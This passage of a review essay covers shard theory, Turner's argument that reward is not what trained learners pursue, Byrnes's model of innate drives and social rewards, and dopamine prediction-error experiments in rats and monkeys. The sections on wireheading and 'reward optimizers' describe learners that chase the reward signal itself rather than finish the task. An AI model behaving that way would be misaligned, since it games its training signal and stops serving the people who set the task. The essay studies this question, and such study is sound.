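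Shard theory explains Stanley Milgram's obedience studies in the same way. In the 1960s, Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. About 65% went to the highest level in the standard version, compared with 40% when the victim was in the same room and about 20% when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. According to shard theory, parents and teachers have rewarded people for obedience since childhood, so an authority in the room activates the obedience shard strongly, and one on the telephone activates it less.

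The direction of these changes is right, but Pope and Turner say that they could not have predicted the rate of obedience in advance. The rate depends on at least two shards, one for obeying and one for sparing the victim, and the theory has no independent way to measure either. If 90% of the volunteers had refused, the theory could have explained that by a strong shard for sparing the victim.

Shard theory's explanation of *projection bias* is riskier. When people choose a snack for next week, those who are hungry now tend to pick a candy bar and those who have just eaten tend to pick fruit. Economists have usually explained this as a mistake in prediction, in which people assume that their future tastes will match their present ones. Pope and Turner think instead that many adults who have just eaten know they will crave the candy bar next week, but pick the fruit because the shards that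 favour health are more active when they choose.

An experimenter could test these explanations by asking people to predict what they will want next week, separately from asking them to choose. If the error is in the prediction, present hunger should shift the predictions as much as the choices. On Pope and Turner's explanation, hunger can shift the choices even when the predictions are accurate.

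On AXRP, Pope gave the related example of someone who hides Oreos from themselves. A person with one fixed value for Oreos and another for fitness would gain nothing by hiding them, since they could just leave them alone. Hiding them makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates an influence that is otherwise inactive, because the influences active now can keep it inactive. But economists also explain such behaviour without shards, by supposing that people overvalue whatever is immediate. That explanation has more trouble with cases where only the biscuit's visibility changes, not how soon someone could eat it.

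To show that shard theory can't explain just anything, Pope and Turner invent the false claim that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers. Someone's history with sunflowers might include pleasant walks and nice views, but nothing that would have rewarded giving in to other people. The theory therefore correctly predicts that people have no shard that makes them timid around sunflowers.

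Shard theory does rule out motives with no relevant history of reward, such as sunflower timidity, but nobody thought people had that motive. A surprising motive that people do have would test the theory better, especially one that appears at full strength the first time a person is in the relevant situation. Pope and Turner would then have to find an earlier reward that could have built it or concede that it was inborn.

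### Why reward would not become the goal

The baby's juice shard supports plans that lead to juice. It could instead have come to support plans that activate her sugar-reward circuit, and the best such plan might be to stimulate the circuit with an electrode. AI researchers call directly stimulating one's own reward system *wireheading*. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that learners trained by reward generally won't want to do this. He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward with the task undone to having the task done without reward. He illustrates his argument with someone who goes out for pizza with friends.

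1. After a reward, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it.
2. Before the first bite, the person was thinking about the world: it will be fun to see my friends, the shop is nearby, this slice is mine.
3. Rewards like this one therefore build motives about friends and pizza.
4. The person judges new plans by the motives they already have, and can foresee that after wireheading they would no longer spend evenings with friends.
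5. So the person turns down the wire.

The second step is a claim about what people happen to think, and it can be false. Turner's example is someone who goes into the pizza shop thinking "this is going to be so rewarding". Credit goes to that thought too, and the person becomes slightly more likely to act for the sake of reward. The conclusion is therefore a matter of degree. A parent who runs after a toddler near a road is thinking about the toddler, while someone who books a massage is probably thinking about how it will feel.

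Turner expects readers to ask why a young learner wouldn't think about reward from the start. He imagines a robot that earns rewards by putting away trash in a blue room. The robot could also learn to act for the sake of blue walls, and he sees no reason to single out reward from everything else that accompanies a finished task. He responds the same way to the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people want that above all else.

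As with the friend and the dog, past reward can't distinguish between two things that always came together. The training alone therefore doesn't show that the learner must want reward, but it doesn't favour wanting pizza over wanting reward either. To argue that the learner wants pizza, Turner needs his claim about which thoughts were active.

He also discusses proofs that certain algorithms eventually learn the policy that earns the most reward. These proofs assume that the learner tries everything or already has a complete model of what every action leads to. A person who met these conditions would cross the world to take cocaine if it were rewarding enough. Real people can decline to try it, and then no reward ever strengthens the decision to take it.

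Turner therefore expects that people usually won't wirehead, but other accounts imply this too. Someone who cared only about lifetime reward might avoid cocaine because they foresee that it would reduce their reward in later years. Someone who acted from habit would avoid it because they had never formed the habit of taking it.

Turner has since narrowed the essay's claims twice. The first version said that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he wrote that this is not true in general and changed the text to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The correction was needed because a policy-gradient update can make the chosen action more likely by weakening connections that were working against it. So "credit goes to the thoughts that were active" is only a rough description, even for the algorithms Turner had most in mind.

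The second change was a note, added in September 2023, that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods. People plan, and their brains seem to store value estimates, so human learning falls outside that class. According to the essay itself, its main lessons probably apply more widely, though the algorithm will affect which values develop.

### Learners that do pursue reward

The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that this limit leaves little of interest in the essay. He points to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go. It searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. The estimates can be wrong, but with enough search the program reaches the end of the game, where only the actual reward counts. Gwern adds that chess and Go programs of this type will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because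 the reward for winning is the same whatever the margin.

Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the learned estimates, and that those may track something that went along with reward in the past, such as winning. The sacrifices show that keeping pieces wasn't the programs' goal, but not whether the goal was winning or reward, since in these games the two always come together. A person considering a career or a marriage can't search to the end and read off the total reward. They have to stop early and rely on learned estimates for the rest, and Turner's argument applies to those estimates.

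In Gwern's other example, the original algorithm does no planning. Suppose a crude policy-gradient method trains a simple network to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. If training stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left. A network that also receives its own history of rewards as an input can learn to switch to the right lever after a handful of failures, with no further training. The policy-gradient method has then produced a second learner inside the network, which adjusts its choices to reward.

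This is a good reply to the claim that model-free training can never produce a learner that follows reward, but it is weaker evidence about what the learner wants. A person who changes bakeries after five bad loaves is also using a history of rewards, and may be doing so because they want good bread. Turner's test cannot be applied here because it needs a task that can be separated from reward, and the levers do nothing except deliver reward.

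Gwern also thinks that people, because they plan, pursue reward as far as their intelligence and knowledge allow. The usual counterexample is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user a lifetime of wonderful simulated experiences. Many people say they would not leave their families for it. Defenders of Gwern's view answer that people do pursue reward but add it up badly, so one vivid image of an abandoned family outweighs decades of simulated pleasure. If they are right, people who reason more carefully about their future experiences should be more willing to enter, but neither side has offered data on this.

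### Value estimates and pleasure

A more technical objection is that a value estimate is, by definition, a prediction of future reward. If the brain picks the plan with the highest estimate, it seems to be pursuing reward, whatever the person was thinking about.

Turner's reasoning suggests, in reply, that the brain learns its value estimates from past rewards, so they respond to the features of a plan that went along with those rewards. Someone who has never had an electrode in their brain has no reason to give the electrode a high estimate, even if they understand what it does. Picking the plan with the highest learned estimate is therefore different from picking the plan that would produce the most reward.

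But this only protects people who haven't tried the electrode. A single session would produce an enormous prediction error and sharply raise the estimate. Turner accepts this. He recommends keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can foresee what pressing the button would do to it, and adds that parents should keep cocaine out of the crib for similar reasons. On this view, a person's ends are safe from wireheading as long as the person can foresee its effects and avoid it. The reply also doesn't explain how the visitor's friend could become an end, since the estimates that favour her fade once the smiles stop.

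Some people seem to want pleasure for its own sake, and *Reward is not the optimization target* acknowledges this. Turner expects most people to have some motives about reward, but expects these to be weaker than their motives about the world. In a footnote, he thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry.

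This is close to Turner's own definition of a reward optimizer, which also uses pizza as an example. The difference is that pleasure may not be the reward signal. Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the reward prediction error and doubts that they are the same. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, complained that "maximizing reward" could refer to several things. In a person it could mean having pleasant feelings, setting off the inborn circuits, or producing bursts of dopamine, and someone could want the first without caring about the other two.

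The same ambiguity affects an argument about timing. In a December 2025 follow-up on TurnTrout, Turner restated an earlier argument that learners form their main motives before they know about reward, so reward comes too late to be one of them. He withdrew it for language models, which have read about reward before anyone trains them with it, but wrote that it still seems to apply to people, who value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. However, a toddler can notice that something feels good without knowing about the brain. If the feeling comes with the juice every time, it can also be credited every time. The argument makes it unlikely that children want dopamine, but it doesn't settle how much they want pleasant feelings.

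People's answers may differ from one motive to the next. Someone who would take the pleasure of pizza without the pizza might refuse a pill that made them feel their child was safe while the child was in danger. They would then value pizza largely for the feeling it gives, but their child's safety for its own sake.

### How loosely the theory defines a shard

Readers of the original essay asked how many neurons make up a shard, whether neurons move between shards, and how an observer would tell where one shard stops. Pope and Turner had no answers. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether the same shard can both suggest plans and judge them, or whether different shards do each. Pope declined to say, because he saw no evidence for preferring one division over another.

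His caution is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. Elsewhere in the interview, Pope said that food preferences rarely depend on abstract questions about what sort of person one wants to be. Filan replied that he is a vegan and that abstract considerations do decide what he orders. Pope said this was unusual and tentatively suggested that people learn a preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which could lead some of them to extend their moral concern to animals. That may be true, but it adds a new shard to explain a case that the theory had made seem unlikely, and the definition doesn't limit how often one can do this.

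David Udell, in a 2022 overview, calls shard theory a research program on how patterns of reward relate to the values that learners acquire. Sympathetic readers have split it into as many as nine claims, which helps because some are much easier to test than others. Researchers can train a network on known rewards and look for separate, context-dependent influences inside it, which they can't yet do with a person.

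Critics from psychology and neuroscience have also found the theory incomplete. In the forum post *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024), ErisApprentice finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but argues that it leaves out top-down influences on learning, which could spread a lesson beyond the situation where it was learned. For instance, a person who decides to be more honest after one painful conversation may change how they act at work and at home, though the reward came in only one place.

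Shard theory would rule out more if it listed the inborn rewards, because nobody could then make up a new one to suit each case. Pope and Turner give only a few candidates, such as sugar and smiles. Byrnes also thinks that the cortex learns mostly from scratch, but he gives the inborn circuits a much larger role and has tried to describe what some of them do.

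## Byrnes's account of innate drives, learned desires and social motives

Steven Byrnes proposes more innate rewards than Pope and Turner do. He expects dozens of innate drives, including several that concern other people, and has tried to work out what circuits could produce them. In shard theory, a motive can help to preserve itself once it has formed, but Byrnes thinks it lasts only as long as reward keeps supporting it.

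### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether a region has to learn its job. The *Learning Subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its early outputs are close to random, and it becomes useful only through experience. The *Steering Subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes build its circuits for specific jobs, such as making a mouse run when a dark shape expands overhead.

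Byrnes thinks that both of his subsystems are ancient and that they work together on every decision. On his account, a hunger striker's wish for freedom depends on innate drives, as hunger does, so the strike is not a contest between reason in the cortex and hunger in the brainstem. His division of the brain resembles the "triune brain", an old theory that put a reasoning cortex on top of a primitive reptilian core, but he rejects that theory because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all its supposed layers.

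The steering part has no direct access to most of what the learning part has learned. Genes can't connect the hypothalamus to a person's neurons for debt or soy sauce, for the same reason Turner gave about the concept of death. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors connect the two parts. Each predictor takes activity in the cortex as its input and learns to forecast one signal in the steering part, such as the taste of salt or a rise in arousal. He thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them.

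His essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives the example of someone who thinks about eating a salty cracker. If the person is short of salt, the loop would run like this:

1. The thought produces a pattern of activity in the cortex.
2. A predictor trained on earlier mouthfuls responds to this pattern by forecasting salt.
3. The hypothalamus and brainstem combine the forecast with information about the body's salt level and issue a reward.
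4. The reward keeps the thought in mind long enough to direct movement. A thought with a bad score would have given way to another.
5. The person eats the cracker, and the actual taste corrects the predictor if its forecast was wrong.

The reward in the third step came before any salt reached the tongue, so reward here depends partly on what the learner believes, unlike in a standard textbook model. The same thought can also lose its appeal without any relearning, as with the simulated agents that sensed their own needs.

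Byrnes thinks the brain compares some options side by side, but two full plans, such as going to the gym and going to a café, would need many of the same neurons at once. In his account, people therefore think of one plan and then the other, and the one that scores better stays in mind. This differs from the bidding in shard theory.

Neuroscientists have found many inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes presents the rest of the loop as his own view and doesn't claim that neuroscientists agree on it. Evidence that specific concepts reliably form in predictable places would count against his division, as it would against Turner's argument about the genome.

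### How a concept becomes a desire

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes defines a *desire* as a learned concept that was active immediately before a reward and now seems good in itself. For example, the concept could be world peace or a nap.

The essay about the cracker illustrates the process with a planner who starts with no desires and a simple-minded demon who edits her desires. Suppose the planner assigns 10 points of desire to a party, and the party brings a reward of −5. The demon notices the gap and makes whatever the planner is thinking about less desirable. Because the demon doesn't understand parties, it may blame the music when the other guests were the problem. In a brain, the reward prediction error would play the demon's role.

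Blocking then favours whichever concept predicts a reward first, as it favoured the friend over the late-arriving dog. A child learns that candy predicts a certain reward. Years later, the child learns that activity in certain neurons predicts it too, but by then no prediction error remains to make the neurons attractive. This provides a mechanism for Turner's argument that reward comes too late to be a main motive. Like Turner, Byrnes still expects people to have a weak wish for reward itself.

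In May 2025 Byrnes added a rule about timing. If a person wants to do X, then either reward has followed X within about a second in the past and still does, or the person is doing X as a means to something they consciously have in mind. For example, someone who climbs the stairs to get a sweater may get no reward from climbing, but they are thinking about the sweater.

Byrnes used this rule to argue that feeling liked must bring immediate reward. Being liked has practical benefits, but most of them come much later, and people who enjoy being liked aren't usually thinking about them.

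Byrnes bases the rule on his view of how credit assignment works in the brain, and he cites no experiment that measured the one-second limit. Learning from digestion could still fit this limit if late signals reactivate the brain's representation of the flavour, as sickness signals did in the amygdala.

When a reader asked what counts as reward in the rule, Byrnes replied that it includes reactions such as disgust or arousal when learned predictors trigger them, but not the brain's learned estimate of how good a thought is. Including those reactions makes the rule much harder to refute. If a widow tends her late husband's roses for years, with nobody to admire them and no further purpose in mind, Byrnes can say that thinking of her husband triggers a reward each time. To refute the rule, someone would have to measure the reward signal and find a lasting motive with neither continuing reward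 nor a conscious purpose.

### When the reward stops

If a desire no longer predicts reward, negative errors weaken it, as they lowered the value of the bus ride after the friend moved away. Byrnes's everyday evidence is that someone who finds a favourite activity completely miserable and embarrassing might try it once more, but probably not ten more times if it is just as bad each time. Conditioning experiments on extinction, the fading of a learned response after reward stops, test the same idea in animals.

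On this view, something can be an end and still depend on reward. The visitor may want her friend's company for no further reason, and in that sense it is an end, but she would stop wanting it if it stopped being rewarding. Byrnes therefore accepts the third link of the account, that what reward has strengthened can become an end, on the condition that reward keeps maintaining it.

In shard theory, motives are more likely to survive on their own. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes a man who is several years into a campaign for nuclear disarmament when someone offers him a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed and wouldn't finish it if he were content. In shard theory's terms, his disarmament shard opposes a plan that would weaken it. With enough foresight, it could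 keep opposing such plans for the rest of his life.

Byrnes agrees that the man would refuse the drug. But refusing it prevents only one change, and he can't stop learning from ordinary life, even if he avoids particular experiences. If the meetings become humiliating and imagining a safer world no longer moves him, his enthusiasm will fade even if he saw this coming and wanted to prevent it.

People don't always want to prevent such changes. Byrnes writes that he wouldn't mind starting to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. His account implies that, however much he would mind losing that love, it will last only if something about the children, or about thinking of them, remains rewarding.

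### How thinking alone can bring reward

Suppose someone hears a confusing remark from a person they admire and realizes an hour later that it was a compliment. Byrnes thinks the realization triggers a real reward signal, even though nothing outside the listener's head has changed. He uses a simpler example, a fear of spiders, to explain how this could work.

An inborn circuit can detect a big spider in view, but it can't directly detect that one is behind the sofa, because that is a belief. Both situations are dangerous, so both should stay unpleasant.

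Suppose that all the learning happens *after* the reward signal, in the value estimates. Seeing a spider gives a reward of −1, and knowing about an unseen one gives 0. The learner divides its estimate between two features, "spider nearby" and "in view", using the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.5. After one sighting, each feature has a value of −0.5. An unseen spider has only the first feature, so its estimated value is −0.5. But no negative reward follows, so the estimate shrinks to −0.25 after one such experience and −0.125 after two. Eventually the learner fears only the spiders it can see, and it can get rid of the fear by closing its eyes.

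Now suppose that some learning also happens upstream of the reward signal. A predictor has learned from spider sightings to forecast the inborn alarm, and its forecast can trigger a weaker alarm when no spider is in view. An unseen spider then triggers the weaker alarm, which gives a reward of, say, −0.5. The value estimate is already −0.5, so the error is 0 and the fear remains.

The same problem then arises for the predictor, unless something stops it from unlearning its own response. Byrnes suggests that it may learn only while the person is paying attention to what they see, not while they are imagining or remembering. Its forecast can also confirm itself, because it triggers the alarm it predicts. He connects this to what the writer Scott Alexander calls "trapped priors". A person with a spider phobia may meet thousands of harmless spiders without losing the fear, and may need carefully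 designed exposure therapy to change it.

Learning in the predictors that help produce the reward signal makes Byrnes's account more similar to shard theory. In his account, desires fade without reward, but these predictors may stay the same for years. A motive that outlasts every external reward is therefore compatible with both accounts. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to find out whether the brain was still producing an internal reward.

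### The proposed compassion and spite circuit

It isn't obvious why a friend's toothache should bother someone whose own mouth is undamaged. According to *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, empathy arises by default from how mammalian brains work and didn't have to evolve as a special ability. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* likewise proposes that people model others with the same circuits they use for themselves, so they feel empathy for anything they model as similar to themselves.

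Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). He argues that "I am happy" and "someone else is happy" are not very similar, and that brains easily learn different feelings about situations that have something in common. By the same reasoning as in the spider calculation, if watching a friend eat cake feels good at first only because it resembles eating cake, the feeling should fade when the watcher gets no cake. It might last longer in families who usually eat together, but it should disappear wherever one person's pleasure regularly brings the other nothing.

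Byrnes therefore looks for a mechanism that produces a real reward signal in response to another person's feelings. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposes a circuit that would work as follows when the visitor sees her friend:

1. Inborn detectors respond to the friend's face and voice. A learned predictor can produce the same response when the visitor merely thinks about her.
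2. For a fraction of a second, the visitor's attention moves away from her own bodily feelings. Any activity in her cortex that represents a feeling now reflects how her friend seems to feel.
3. A predictor that learned from the visitor's own pleasure and displeasure responds to this activity. Because the person detector is active, the steering part treats the result as the friend's feeling.
4. The circuit turns that feeling into reward. The sign depends on whether the visitor sees the other person as a friend or an enemy, and the size depends on her momentary arousal, which reflects how important the interaction seems.

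Byrnes draws this as a circuit and gives no equation, but the simplest version would be a product:

reward = friend (+1) or enemy (−1) × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose a neighbour's mild annoyance counts as −2 and the visitor's arousal is 1. The reward is −2 if she sees the neighbour as a friend and +2 if she sees him as an enemy. If she sees her boss as just as much a friend, but her arousal with the boss is 3, the same annoyance gives a reward of −6.

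Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four streams. They also depend on whether the other person is thinking about the learner at the time.

| | Other person is thinking of something else | Other person is thinking about the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy Reward*: wanting the friend to be happy | *Approval Reward*: wanting the friend's liking and admiration |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: wanting the enemy to suffer | *Provocation Reward*: wanting to pick a fight |

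The four names describe clusters of situations, and a single circuit produces all four rewards. It responds especially strongly to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact with the visitor is usually thinking about her. Many of her rewards therefore come when someone is pleased with her, so she comes to want other people's approval as well as their happiness.

Byrnes is very confident about the inborn detectors and the learned predictors, and fairly confident about the shift of attention. He describes the circuit as speculative and oversimplified at best. Almost all animals behave differently towards their own species, so they very probably have some inborn way of recognizing it. Byrnes also cites experiments in which rats chose a path that helped another rat, and others in which rats freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. But he grants that rats might simply find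 another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which wouldn't require the machinery for reading feelings.

As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has found the neurons that would represent friend and enemy. He expects them to be two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, as the groups for hunger and fullness do. He suggests looking for the neurons for "thinking of a person" by locating the brainstem's face detector and studying each place it connects to.

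The proposal would be in serious doubt if researchers mapped those connections and found nothing that combined signals from faces, voices and touch, or if disabling the circuit removed compassion but left the desire for approval intact. Byrnes also claims that inborn social reactions can respond directly to what other people feel but not to what they see or think, a claim that a counterexample could refute. He tentatively predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion than other people do, but he hasn't checked.

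### From sympathy and approval to pride and norms

Sympathy Reward can lead to both kindness and dehumanization. It makes the visitor feel bad when her friend is suffering, and she can end that feeling by helping or by looking away. If looking away isn't enough, she may persuade herself that her friend is fine, or start to see the friend as unimportant, less than a person, or an enemy.

Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people don't always look away from someone who is suffering. He thinks Approval Reward is part of the answer, because people enjoy imagining that others see them as compassionate. Anxiety can also keep a person's attention on a suffering friend, and separate drives such as love may contribute.

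People can care about strangers they will never meet. Byrnes imagines being offered a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens and get his wife a bubble tea. He wouldn't press it, even though nobody would ever know, because thinking about the aliens' suffering immediately feels bad. He suggests that the brain updates its model of what counts as a person only when people are physically present. If so, the absence of consequences can't teach someone that distant suffering doesn't matter.

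One reader objected that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button, and that the risk of punishment explains more of human decency than social instincts do. Another pointed out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day, and argued that much of morality comes from culture. Byrnes agreed that indifference is common, but said he was explaining how compassion is possible at all. He replied that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, especially from people they see as high-status. But if compassion is this easy to switch off, the circuit alone explains little about whom a person will care for, and the reader's argument about culture still applies there.

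Approval Reward can also come from imagining others' approval. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans can put on a pair, picture the friends' reaction and get a faint reward at once. Byrnes identifies this with pride. He wouldn't be surprised if this happened to some people 10,000 times a day, mostly without their noticing, though he has no measurements.

He explains norm-following in the same way. People learn to do what their friends and idols would approve of, so 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. People can follow norms even in private, because consciously believing that nobody will find out doesn't immediately remove the bad feeling of being caught. Approval also affects which motives people regard as their own. In a group that admires solitary walks and looks down on reading, someone who likes both may think of walking as what they really want and reading as an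 addiction.

Byrnes thinks people can seek approval as an end in itself, not always as a means to prestige. Suppose a man brings Zoe good news. Byrnes thinks the man wants her to be happy with him for its own sake, and that any later admiration is incidental. On the prestige view, he wants her to be happy because she will then admire him more. Byrnes considers the dispute minor because both views predict much the same behaviour, but it matters a great deal for the third link because the views differ on whether the man has acquired a new end or only a new means.

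A reader questioned whether Approval Reward could explain how people began to *enforce* norms. Punishing liars wins approval if everyone already takes it as a sign of honesty, but before anyone had made that connection it would have won none, so nobody would have had a reason to start. Sympathy for victims could explain why people punish harmful acts, but not why they punish offences against fashion.

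Byrnes replied with a two-stage explanation. In the first stage, people get angry for reasons unrelated to norms. For example, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, but their parents will buy only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to treat her as an enemy. In the second stage, after seeing many such quarrels, people learn to infer what someone values from what makes them angry. If Carol admires Doris, and Doris values honesty, Carol can then win Doris's approval by getting angry at a liar. The reader found this plausible but wanted to know more about how a person comes to count as an enemy. The first stage depends on that mechanism, which Byrnes hasn't worked out in detail.

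A commenter on *Social drives 1* listed several feelings that don't seem to fit the four streams, including envy of a friend's award, admiration for a rival and guilt about something nobody will discover. Byrnes replied that envy is a form of frustrated craving and not specifically social. He suggested that someone who admires a rival may switch between seeing them as a friend and as an enemy within a second or two. He attributed private guilt to a lingering sense that someone might find out.

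The commenter worried that Byrnes was adding parts to the model as he went along, and suggested some experiments. In one, prompts would alternate between a rival's admirable and blameworthy qualities while electrodes recorded the muscles of the cheek and brow. If Byrnes is right, the two muscles should respond in turn, with little overlap. Byrnes doubted that the experiment would settle anything, because even if both muscles were active together, the two states might have alternated too quickly for the recording to separate them.

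Byrnes acknowledged the risk of inventing explanations after the fact, and said he almost never has two plausible hypotheses for an experiment to decide between. But if he could explain either result of an experiment equally well, the everyday examples that fit his account are weak evidence for it too. Stronger support would have to come from finding the circuit in a brain.

### Desires that fit reward too closely or not closely enough

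Over time, learning brings a person's desires closer to whatever their inborn circuits reward. Byrnes calls this *sculpting*. He is mainly concerned with how it could go wrong in future AI systems, but he also gives the human example that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted.

Someone who has never smoked may have no desire for cigarettes, even though their brain would respond to nicotine with strong rewards. If they smoked for a month, learning would correct this mismatch between desire and reward, and they would start to crave cigarettes. Their desires would then predict reward more accurately, but before smoking they wanted to be healthy and free of cravings, and by that standard the change is for the worse. This is *over-sculpting*, in which desires fit the reward so closely that they also fit its flaws.

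Avoiding cigarettes prevents the change, as declining cocaine does in Turner's argument. Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration".

The same strategy can protect desires that would be better changed. A man who grew up distrusting foreigners might avoid meeting any because he fears that he would come to like them. His distrust would survive for the same reason as the non-smoker's indifference to cigarettes. This is *under-sculpting*, in which a person's desires stop changing too soon. Their desires then depend heavily on which ones happened to form first. A learner can have both problems at once, as when someone is addicted to cigarettes and has never given vegetables a fair try.

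Under-sculpted desires can also be a poor guide in unfamiliar situations. Someone who wants to be helpful may not know whether talking an unhappy believer out of their religion would help, because some of what they associate with helpfulness favours doing so and some doesn't. Byrnes thinks people resolve such cases by imagining them from different angles and noticing how each version feels. Their innate drives can respond to each imagined version, so they can form a new desire about a situation they have never been in.

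## Brain recording and stimulation in animals

Models of credit assignment predict which cells should become active and when. Experimenters can record from those cells while an animal learns, then switch them on or off to see whether the animal learns something different. Most of this work concerns dopamine.

### Dopamine responses move from reward to cue

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from the midbrains of macaque monkeys with the error term in temporal-difference learning. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, between 55 and 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons fitted the error term. These neurons fired more when the monkey received an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward, and less when an expected reward failed to arrive. A fully expected reward did not change their firing.

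The pattern develops with experience. When a sip of juice or a piece of apple comes at a random time, dopamine neurons respond to the food. If a tone or light repeatedly precedes the food, they come to respond less to the food and more to the tone or light. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* describes this transfer in both monkeys and rodents. In the example of the visitor and her friend, the error likewise moves from the smile to the first sign that a visit will happen.

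The match impressed neuroscientists, but it was only a correlation. Neurons that responded to surprise without affecting what the monkey learned would have fired at the same moments.

Dopamine also varies in ways that a prediction error doesn't explain. In *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, Murray, Amjad and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine at 37 sites in the striatum of two rhesus monkeys as they moved their eyes to targets for large or small amounts of liquid. The dopamine response to the target followed the prediction error at 22 of the sites. But dopamine was also higher during long stretches in which the monkey was performing well, and this held at 12 of the 16 sites in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. This relationship remained after the researchers statistically removed the prediction error, and dopamine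 was more strongly related to performance on upcoming trials than on recent ones. If the same dopamine response reflects both surprise and engagement, the receiving neurons must either separate the two or learn more during periods of engagement. The study can't show which happens, because it used only two monkeys and no stimulation.

### Stimulating dopamine neurons undoes blocking

*A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the dopamine prediction-error signal causes learning. The study used blocking, in which a fully predicted reward normally produces little learning about a new cue.

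Rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water was available at a port in the wall. Then a lamp came on with the sound, and the sugar water arrived as before. When the lamp later came on alone, these rats spent less time at the port than rats that had heard an unfamiliar sound with the lamp. The familiar sound had blocked learning about the lamp, as the friend blocked learning about her dog.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave rats the same training but used *optogenetics*, a technique that lets light from an implanted fibre switch on chosen neurons. They activated dopamine neurons on one side of the brain for one second as the rat received the expected sugar. If a burst of dopamine works as a prediction error, the rat should learn about the lamp as though the sugar had been a surprise.

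As predicted, the stimulated rats responded to the lamp more than two control groups did on the first test trial. One control group lacked the light-sensitive protein, and the other received the same stimulation between trials, when it could not signal that the sugar was surprising. But averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, perhaps because no sugar followed the lamp during the test and the rats were already unlearning the association.

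Steinberg and colleagues tested whether stimulation had made the sugar more enjoyable, which would have given the rats a better reward to learn from. They stimulated the neurons while rats drank one of two equally liked flavours of sugar water, and the rats' preferences didn't shift.

The same team also replaced the sugar with plain water. Control rats soon lost interest in the sound. Rats whose dopamine neurons were stimulated as they got the water kept going to the port about as promptly as before. The next day, without stimulation, they still reached the port sooner than the controls, although they no longer spent more time there. Other experimenters have found that briefly pausing dopamine firing in rats can act as a negative prediction error.

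These experiments strongly support the account's second link, that reward strengthens whatever credit assignment marks. Every rat in the blocking experiment got the same sugar, and a signal inside the brain caused the difference in learning. The water experiment also fits Byrnes's view that a desire lasts as long as something keeps producing the reward signal, even if the original reward is gone. But the water experiment covered only two days, and a motive that a person keeps for decades may depend on other processes.

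### Value or knowledge?

A rat that goes to the port when the lamp comes on may have learned to value the lamp itself, or it may only have learned that sugar follows the lamp. The difference matters for the third link because a cue that an animal values only for the sugar it predicts is still a means.

*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) provides evidence that dopamine helps animals learn what a cue predicts. In three experiments, researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events followed which, sometimes with no reward involved. The rats associated the cues with what came next, whether that was food or another neutral cue, but the cues gained no value of their own.

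Chang, Gardner and colleagues reached a similar view by suppressing brief dopamine responses in rats. This prevented the rats from learning about an unexpected extra reward, as a prediction-error account implies. It also prevented learning when the reward unexpectedly changed in flavour but not in value. The value prediction error should have been zero in that case, so dopamine seems to help build the world model as well as the value estimates.

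Yet animals also work for dopamine stimulation when it leads to nothing else. Rodents repeatedly press levers for it, monkeys prefer options that include it, and mice avoid a chamber in which experimenters inhibit their dopamine neurons. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* reviews these results as evidence that dopamine is a teaching signal for reinforcement learning. Knowing what comes next can't by itself explain why rodents press the lever, unless the stimulation is the outcome they are seeking.

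The results may be compatible. Stimulation right after an action could strengthen that action, while stimulation between two events could strengthen the connection between them. If so, the blocking experiment alone can't show which kind of learning made the rat go to the port. A devaluation test can, because an animal that responds to the lamp only to get the sugar should lose interest in the lamp once it no longer wants the sugar.

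### A window of about two seconds

A burst of dopamine can change the right connections only if something has marked them before the dopamine arrives. Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues looked for this mark in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014). They watched single *spines* in slices of mouse brain. Spines are tiny bumps on a neuron's branches where many incoming connections end, and a larger spine generally means a stronger connection.

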